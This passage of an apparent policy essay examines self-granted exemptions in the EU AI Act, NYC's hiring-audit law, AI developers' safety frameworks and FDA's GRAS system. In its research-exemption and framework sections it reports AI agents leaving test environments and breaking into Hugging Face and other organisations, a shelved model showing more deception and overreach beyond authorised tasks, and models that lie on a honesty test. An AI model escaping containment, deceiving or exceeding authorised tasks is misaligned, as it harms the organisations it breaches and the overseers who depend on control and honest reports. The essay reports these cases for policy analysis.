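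An exempt tool can also do harm while still meeting the condition for its exemption. The Commission treats sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work. Suppose the first version does this and misreads 2% of degrees, mostly foreign ones. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have the wrong qualifications on record for about 200 of them. Some of those applicants would not appear in searches they should have matched, and neither they nor the recruiters would notice. The high-risk duties on accuracy and testing are meant to catch errors like this, but the provider would be lawfully exempt from them.

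### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The law firm Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reports that negotiators restored the duty before the EU's legislators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in late July, keeps a reduced version of the duty.

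The main argument for dropping registration was cost. A system that really meets a condition should pose no significant risk, and the provider must still document its assessment, which authorities can request. The draft guidelines make this argument look stronger, because they treat an interview scheduler and a program that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications as listed but exempt. Each would need a written assessment and a register entry, and thousands of such entries could make the few doubtful ones hard to find.

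The legislators, by contrast, called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". An authority can request an assessment only for a system it knows about. Without a register, a provider that wrongly exempted itself would look the same as one that had never made a listed system. The Commission also encourages buyers to check the database, so an employer could find out that a supplier had declared its hiring software exempt and ask why.

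The amending law removes from each entry both the short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still gives the provider, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition claimed, and whether the system is still on the market. Outsiders will be able to count how often companies claim each condition, much as Brookings counted agencies' reasons, but they won't see the companies' grounds for claiming it.

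Deleting the summary can't save the provider much writing, because it still has to explain its reasons in the assessment. It may save more in legal fees, since lawyers would have vetted every public sentence. Losing the country list could matter more than it appears to, because national authorities do most of the checking, and one in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether a system is on sale there. Police and border systems go in a section of the register that is closed to the public.

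The amending law postpones the classification rules for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it does not expressly postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty. Since a provider has nothing to register until it has used Article 6(3), the duty should in practice start in December 2027 too. Legislators justified the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards and national oversight bodies were slow to arrive.

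The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company with a CV-ranking tool therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and change it little afterwards. The company will also be the first to judge whether a later change is big enough to count as substantial.

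The register will also omit any provider that decides its system is not on the list at all. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. If the company markets its CV database as a general document organiser and never mentions hiring, it needs no assessment and no entry. An employer that then uses it for hiring may take on the provider's duties, but it will carry them out only if it realises this. US agencies can avoid assessment in the same way, by never presuming a use to be high-impact.

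### The research exemption and the 2026 break-ins

Article 2 of the AI Act also exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It separately exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research. Legislators wrote these exemptions, but a developer decides for itself which of its activities they cover and does not have to tell anyone.

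One reason for such an exemption is that a system confined to a laboratory can do little harm to outsiders. Confinement failed twice in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations.

The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the Act on the most capable models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports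 that the Office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

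Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that both incidents happened during tests, which Article 2 exempts. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission, because it seems aimed at trials that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and neither company intended to run one.

The argument for applying the Act, as people familiar with the Commission's thinking described it to Bloomberg, is that the break-ins were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from a model's development. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes ways to do this. If the duty began only at release, the reference to development would have less effect. Defenders of the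 companies could reply that it would still have some, because a developer that releases a model would then have to account for how it built the model. On that reading, a test of an unreleased model would stay exempt.

Much may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the EU market when the company tested it. If it was, the exemption for testing before release is a weak defence. OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July, before the Office could fine anyone, so a court might also have to decide whether the new powers apply to earlier incidents.

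The exemption seems to have widened as the technology changed, as the one for "relatively untested deepwater" may have done in the Gulf of Mexico. When testing a model meant asking it questions on a closed computer, the exemption covered activity that rarely affected outsiders. The same wording now also covers tests of agents that can act on other people's systems. The break-ins can still violate other laws, since Article 2 requires exempt research to comply with the rest of EU law.

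Still, scrapping the exemption could make dangerous behaviour harder to find. Developers find it by testing, and if every test carried the same duties as a release, some would test less or test elsewhere. Legislators could instead exempt tests only while the system cannot affect anyone outside, so that a developer would lose the exemption if containment failed.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use software to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The law is one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

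The law covers software whose output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and the law doesn't require the employer to explain why it decided that a tool isn't covered.

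Laws can treat the same software very differently. Suppose a program ranks job applicants, and recruiters give its ranking the same weight as the interview and the references.

| Rule | Likely result | Record if the body decides it is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk, because the ranking influences the choice and probably profiles applicants | Written assessment and register entry |
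| M-25-21, for a US agency's own hiring | Presumed high-impact, but the agency may decide that the ranking is not a principal basis | Written note and published summary |
| Local Law 144 | Probably not covered, because the ranking does not outweigh the other factors | None |

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of 391 employers, found published audits from only 18 of them, or under 5%. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software is not covered, or may be breaking the law. Because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, a missing audit does not prove a violation.

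In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that gives some evidence about the third possibility. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one possible violation among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 that the department had missed. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but if all 18 are violations, the city caught about 6% of the violations at companies it had examined. A typical employer's chance of being caught would be far lower. If the city examined one covered employer in ten, an invented and probably generous figure, an employer that broke the law would have a 0.6% chance of being caught. In the simple model, the penalty would have to be more than 160 times the cost of an audit to deter an employer that cared only about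 money.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Employers that have exempted themselves, rightly or wrongly, are in this group.

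The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better handling of complaints will probably help least with self-exempted employers, whose applicants may not know that software screened them. Inspections that start without a complaint have a better chance of reaching these employers. The city could ask randomly chosen employers what software they use in hiring and how much their recruiters rely on it. Under the EU's rules, an inspector could begin by reading the provider's written assessment, but a New York inspector would have to reconstruct the employer's reasoning from interviews, possibly years after the decision.

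## Exceptions in AI developers' own safety frameworks

New York's inspectors can hold employers to a law, whereas AI developers write their own frontier safety frameworks, judge whether their models meet the frameworks' thresholds, and can rewrite the frameworks at any time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks these abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model can cross a "High" or a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee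 of OpenAI leaders, which recommends what to do, and senior management decides.

A developer can excuse a model from parts of its safety framework by arguing that a competitor's model is as dangerous and less well guarded, that its own model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or that the framework's wording doesn't cover the case.

### Lowering safeguards because a competitor's are weaker

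OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
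3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a competitor's carelessness could lead OpenAI to lower its own standard without announcing it.

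*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the British research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the thirteen frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. At least six refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | Version | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
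| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without it |
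| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison while deciding whether a model is dangerous. They would never have to announce lowering their safeguards, because by their own assessment the model never needed the stronger ones.

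Anthropic's clause is a clear example of exemption creep. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Google moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept the provision on security levels.

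The companies argue that a safeguard does little good once the danger is available elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that in such a case its own contribution to the risk would be "small", and OpenAI wrote that a careless competitor limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk. The argument has some merit. If anyone can download a model that gives competent advice on making a pathogen, a second company's refusal to give it protects fewer people. Williams and colleagues add a motive that the frameworks leave out. They note that safeguards cost time and money, so a company that keeps them while its competitors don't may lose business.

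Their criticism is that a company has to get three difficult judgements right before it can use the clause safely.

1. **Has the other model crossed a threshold?** In May 2025 Anthropic could not settle this even for its own Claude Opus 4, and applied stronger safeguards while it kept testing. For a competitor's model it would have to rely largely on published results, which may be incomplete or exaggerated.
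2. **Are the other model's safeguards weaker?** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own.
3. **Would lowering safeguards leave the total risk about the same?** For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. GovAI's researchers rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold.

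Mistakes on the first two questions are unlikely to cancel out, because a company saves money if it overrates a competitor's model or underrates the competitor's safeguards.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor doesn't settle the third question. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with an attack, 900 from a popular model that blocks 99% of attempts and 100 from an obscure one that blocks 80%. Then 29 people succeed. If the popular model's developer relaxes its safeguards until they block 85%, its model is still more protective than the competitor's, but 155 people succeed. This invented example assumes that nobody who is refused tries the other model. The companies' argument gets stronger as more people switch.

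The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, regardless of what other chatbots do. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control, since a second risky model adds its own chance of escape, and the two models might interact.

If every developer has an exception clause, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them. Or each may accept a small increase in risk that looks reasonable by itself, while nobody tracks the total.

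A comparison with competitors is easiest to defend when outsiders can check it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* exempts a model from the Code's security measures if a freely downloadable model is more capable. Thieves have little reason to steal the weaker model, and anyone can download the stronger one and test it. But the Code treats capability as a single quantity, so it could exempt a model that is worse than the downloadable one at most things but better at virology.

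### Models that resemble one already assessed

The Code also lets developers do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer starts from a safe reference model, one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment and whose report the EU's AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies, for a particular risk such as cyberattacks, if:

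- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip independent outside evaluation of that risk and needn't give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and needn't publish a summary of the report.

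Siméon Campos uses Anthropic's models to explain the purpose of the exemption in a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*. Anthropic might train a large model (Opus), a medium one (Sonnet) and a small one (Haiku), and release all three together. If it can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a second full assessment would add little. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and names four risks that every developer must consider. Fully evaluating all three models would therefore take about 240 working days of testing, compared with 80 for Opus alone, though teams could run the tests in parallel.

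This is the same idea as the "determination of NEPA adequacy" that the Bureau of Land Management used for the Nevada data centre, but the Code is much better designed. The bureau pointed to a shared parent company, site and roads. Under the Code, an AI developer must compare abilities and safeguards, which bear directly on the risk, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

The Code also seems to guard against gradual increases in capability that go unassessed. A reference model must have completed the full process, so a model that skipped parts of it should not qualify. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten successive increases of 2% would produce a model about 22% more capable than the last one assessed.

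The one exception is that any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can be a reference model without having gone through that process. The developer must still have no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but that is a much weaker requirement than an assessment. Another weakness is that if a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the newer model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime. Outside evaluators and the public, who are the most likely to spot a mistake, also lose access under the rule. That leaves the AI Office, which has the developer's report but may not have tested the model.

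A developer that doesn't claim its model is similar to an earlier one can still avoid outside evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

Some exceptions appear in no clause. They come from how a developer reads its framework when a model is ready for release.

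In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as High for cybersecurity. At that level, the safeguards column of OpenAI's safety framework requires protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put that protection in place and had therefore broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

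OpenAI replied in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, its published report on the model's tests and safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think the model had that ability.

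The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column. OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard responds to a risk, so if the risk requires both abilities, the safeguard should too. But someone checking compliance would look in the safeguards column, which contains no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was unambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

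The unconditional reading seems better to me as a reading of the table, though OpenAI may well be right about what its drafters intended.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. It had classed the model as High on cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason to require nothing. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on this risk, so the company would have failed that requirement if the requirement had applied.

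The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI's own staff wrote that its performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI, supports the company. The model completed none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing when an early assumption proved wrong. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the model lacked long-range autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

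The dispute soon extended beyond coding tools. In March, OpenAI applied its High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. In the table, OpenAI had described the danger as a model that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring". That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that the requirement addressed a real problem, though not that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

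### Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1

Two other disputes are known mainly through the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules. Gallagher gives the group's account, including the companies' replies, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1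 Pro and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

That inference is plausible but unproven. A puzzle test doesn't measure dangerous abilities either, and a model can score higher simply by thinking for longer. But Google's promise covers increases in performance, and nearly tripling a score is surely one. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could see the results. The EU Code is clearer, because it lists an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer among the changes that can require a new report. A developer might therefore need a new report even if only the thinking time had changed.

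In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. That seems right, since a programmer who has handed over a task relies on the agent's account of what it did.

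A numerical limit is much less open to interpretation than OpenAI's table, but xAI still found an exception by disputing which models the limit covered. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so 49% can't show that a model lies less than half the time. Setting a limit with no safety margin encourages developers to stop improving just below it.

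### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, made the strongest promise of any framework. Anthropic would pause if a model reached a certain capability and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason for the change that supports the case against self-granted exemptions. He said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could mean a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors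 were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky is defending the change, so he had a reason to stress the pressure and to deny that it had distorted any decision. Still, he is an insider describing the incentive that the simple model predicts, and in this case an honest answer meant losing months of progress, a far greater burden than doing the study. Without the pause, Anthropic's staff may find it easier to report a dangerous capability, but the report also has less effect. An environmental impact statement involves the same trade-off, since it forces disclosure but can't stop a project.

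In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments". It also credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits. Audits would help with the problem Karnofsky described if the auditors judge whether a capability is present as well as whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

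Competitors' conduct, which in 2023 could justify an exception only in an emergency, had become the argument for changing the rule itself.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and publish material changes.

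Neither law stops a developer from weakening its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not break it or lie about it. A developer that expects to breach a rule can therefore delete the rule first. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to let frameworks change, but it doesn't explain why the developer alone should decide whether a change is an improvement.

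Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. By Gallagher's account, dropping the pause from the scaling policy did not change Anthropic's legal obligations.

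OpenAI now has a separate document too, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework for SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI says it will publish material changes, with justifications, within 30 days. The document repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s cyber thresholds almost word for word as "tiers". But the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the corresponding tier has no such requirement. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, OpenAI could argue that it had at most broken a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company had claimed to follow that policy.

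The EU Code sets a higher standard for changes. Developers that sign it must record how and why they updated their framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". "State-of-the-art" is vague, but it gives a regulator grounds, which Californian officials lack, to object when a developer weakens its rules.

SB 53's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's sales were approaching $20 billion a year, and at that rate it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity probably deters these companies more than the fine.

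### When OpenAI held its own models back

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is the best evidence that developers do sometimes apply their rules against their own interests.

In August, OpenAI reported that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI thus declared a capability at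 the most serious level, despite the pressure Karnofsky had described to declare capabilities absent.

OpenAI was less strict about the order of events, and was still writing some of the rules for its most dangerous models after it had one. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 28 September 2026, four weeks after placing Astra at that level, it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks frontier training should require, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

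The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a finished model in a competitive market is expensive, so the decision is stronger evidence that OpenAI will hold to its standards than any published promise. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

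The case still covers only one company in one autumn, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the AI Office had sent its first formal requests to developers five weeks before the report. In the simple model, both the chance of detection and the penalty had just risen, so even a company that cared only about money would have become more careful. The case also does not show how OpenAI reads an unclear clause, because Jain described a model that had failed the company's tests and would not have needed an exception if it had passed.

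In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. To help others judge exemptions, the assessors could most usefully publish a list of cases in which OpenAI's tests suggested that a model might have crossed a threshold but the company decided that it had not.

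## Which design features have limited the spread of exemptions

Five design features might keep exemptions from spreading: outside review (such as OpenAI's embedded assessors), publication, expiry or periodic review, a right to challenge, and numerical limits. The best evidence for any of them would be a comparison of the number of wrong exemptions in two similar regimes, one with the feature and one without, but few such counts exist. The next best evidence comes from regimes that changed their rules partway through or applied a feature to some cases and not others, and US food law did both.

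### Outside review

Outside review means that someone with nothing to gain from an exemption examines it before it takes effect. In the simple model, this raises q, the chance that someone catches a wrong exemption, because the reviewer sees every case and not just the few that end in complaints. The benefit depends on the reviewer's competence and independence, and on whether the reviewer can reject an exemption.

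The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) reviews new categorical exclusions, but its role has shrunk. In 2010 it told agencies to consult it before publishing a draft exclusion and again after reading the public's comments. An agency could finalize the exclusion only after CEQ had stated in writing that it conformed with NEPA. Scarlett describes a single consultation, after which CEQ writes only that consultation "has concluded", a weaker statement than one of conformity. An agency that adopts another agency's exclusion doesn't need either statement.

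It's hard to say what the stronger version achieved. CEQ's rules already required consultation when the Forest Service created its 2003 exclusion for forest thinning, and the Ninth Circuit still found serious faults in it. CEQ is also part of the White House, so it works for the same President who orders agencies to create exclusions. On the other hand, if an agency dropped a bad draft after a call from CEQ, outsiders would have no way to count it. CEQ could settle the question by publishing the drafts it receives alongside the final versions.

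The regulation of food ingredients provides better evidence. Under a 1958 law, a company that wants to put a new additive in food needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. The industry calls such substances GRAS, for "generally recognized as safe". The company decides for itself whether its ingredient qualifies, and it can start selling without telling FDA. It is still supposed to have evidence that meets the standard for additives, which is a reasonable certainty of no harm.

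FDA has run two voluntary schemes for checking these decisions, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2010). From 1972 a company could petition FDA to confirm that an ingredient was GRAS. FDA then took public comments, reviewed the ingredient's safety and issued a rule. The process used a lot of staff time, so in 1997 FDA proposed a simpler scheme and began using it at once. The company sends a notice explaining its reasoning, and FDA replies that it has no questions, that the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for the GRAS decision, or that it has stopped evaluating the notice at the company's request. Companies have a commercial reason to take part because food manufacturers often prefer ingredients that FDA has looked at.

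FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis for a rule proposed in 2026, gives the outcomes up to March 2025. Subtracting GAO's earlier figures shows how they changed for human food:

| FDA's reply | Notices filed 1998–2008, as decided by October 2009 | All other decisions to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 211 (79%) | 713 (81%) |
| Insufficient basis | 16 (6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
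| Stopped at the company's request | 41 (15%) | 162 (18%) |

In both periods, about one notice in five failed to get a clean reply, so review does catch some problems. But FDA now rarely refuses a notice. Companies withdraw notices instead, and GAO found that FDA sometimes suggests this when a company doesn't answer its questions. A withdrawal doesn't prove that the ingredient is unsafe, since companies had resubmitted 16 withdrawn notices by the time GAO counted. It also doesn't keep the ingredient off the market. Even after FDA finds a notice insufficient, the company may keep selling the ingredient unless FDA takes further action.

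Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have declared GRAS without notifying FDA. FDA assumes between 1,000 and 3,000, using a 2011 estimate of 1,000 as the lower end. If a fifth of those would fail to get a clean reply, that is 200 to 600 ingredients. The true share could be higher, because a company with a weak case has the most reason not to send a notice. It could also be lower. One international food company told GAO that it made about five GRAS decisions a year without notifying FDA, usually for new uses of ingredients already GRAS for other uses.

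The people making these decisions are rarely independent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) summarises a study of 451 decisions from 1997 to 2012, co-written by Pew's own researchers. An employee of the manufacturer made 22% of the decisions, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13%, and an expert panel picked by such a firm made 64%. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels, though two food scientists told GAO that few people are qualified to serve. Companies had sent these decisions to FDA, which had no questions about most such notices. The study shows that the people deciding had a stake in the outcome, but not how often they were wrong.

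In 2010, GAO asked FDA to monitor companies' decisions "through random audits or some other means", which would have answered that question. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented because FDA issued guidance in 2017 on how companies should document their decisions, although such guidance barely counts as monitoring. GAO also closed its recommendation on conflicts of interest after FDA issued guidance in 2022, even though FDA had decided not to make companies report whether their panels were independent. GAO's recommendation that companies tell FDA about every decision is still open.

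In March 2025 the health secretary directed FDA to explore ending self-declaration. Before a proposal came out, Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* reported that FDA would treat ingredients that companies failed to notify it about as unapproved additives. The rule FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 is milder. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company would have to send a notice, with some exceptions, but could sell the ingredient before and during FDA's review. Failing to send a notice would not by itself make the food unlawful, and FDA would only consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to examine. FDA accepts that it lacks the power to require approval, and the health secretary has asked Congress for more authority. Comments close on 9 December 2026, and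 companies would not have to send full notices until 18 months after a final rule took effect.

FDA may not have the staff to read what it receives. *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, warns of a growing backlog of notices that FDA has filed but not reviewed. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen 2026), written for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, makes a similar complaint. The record supports them. FDA finished 79% of its reviews within 180 days from 1998 to 2004, but only 44% from 2005 to 2008, when it was short of money and had lost key staff. It was getting about 25 notices a year at the time.

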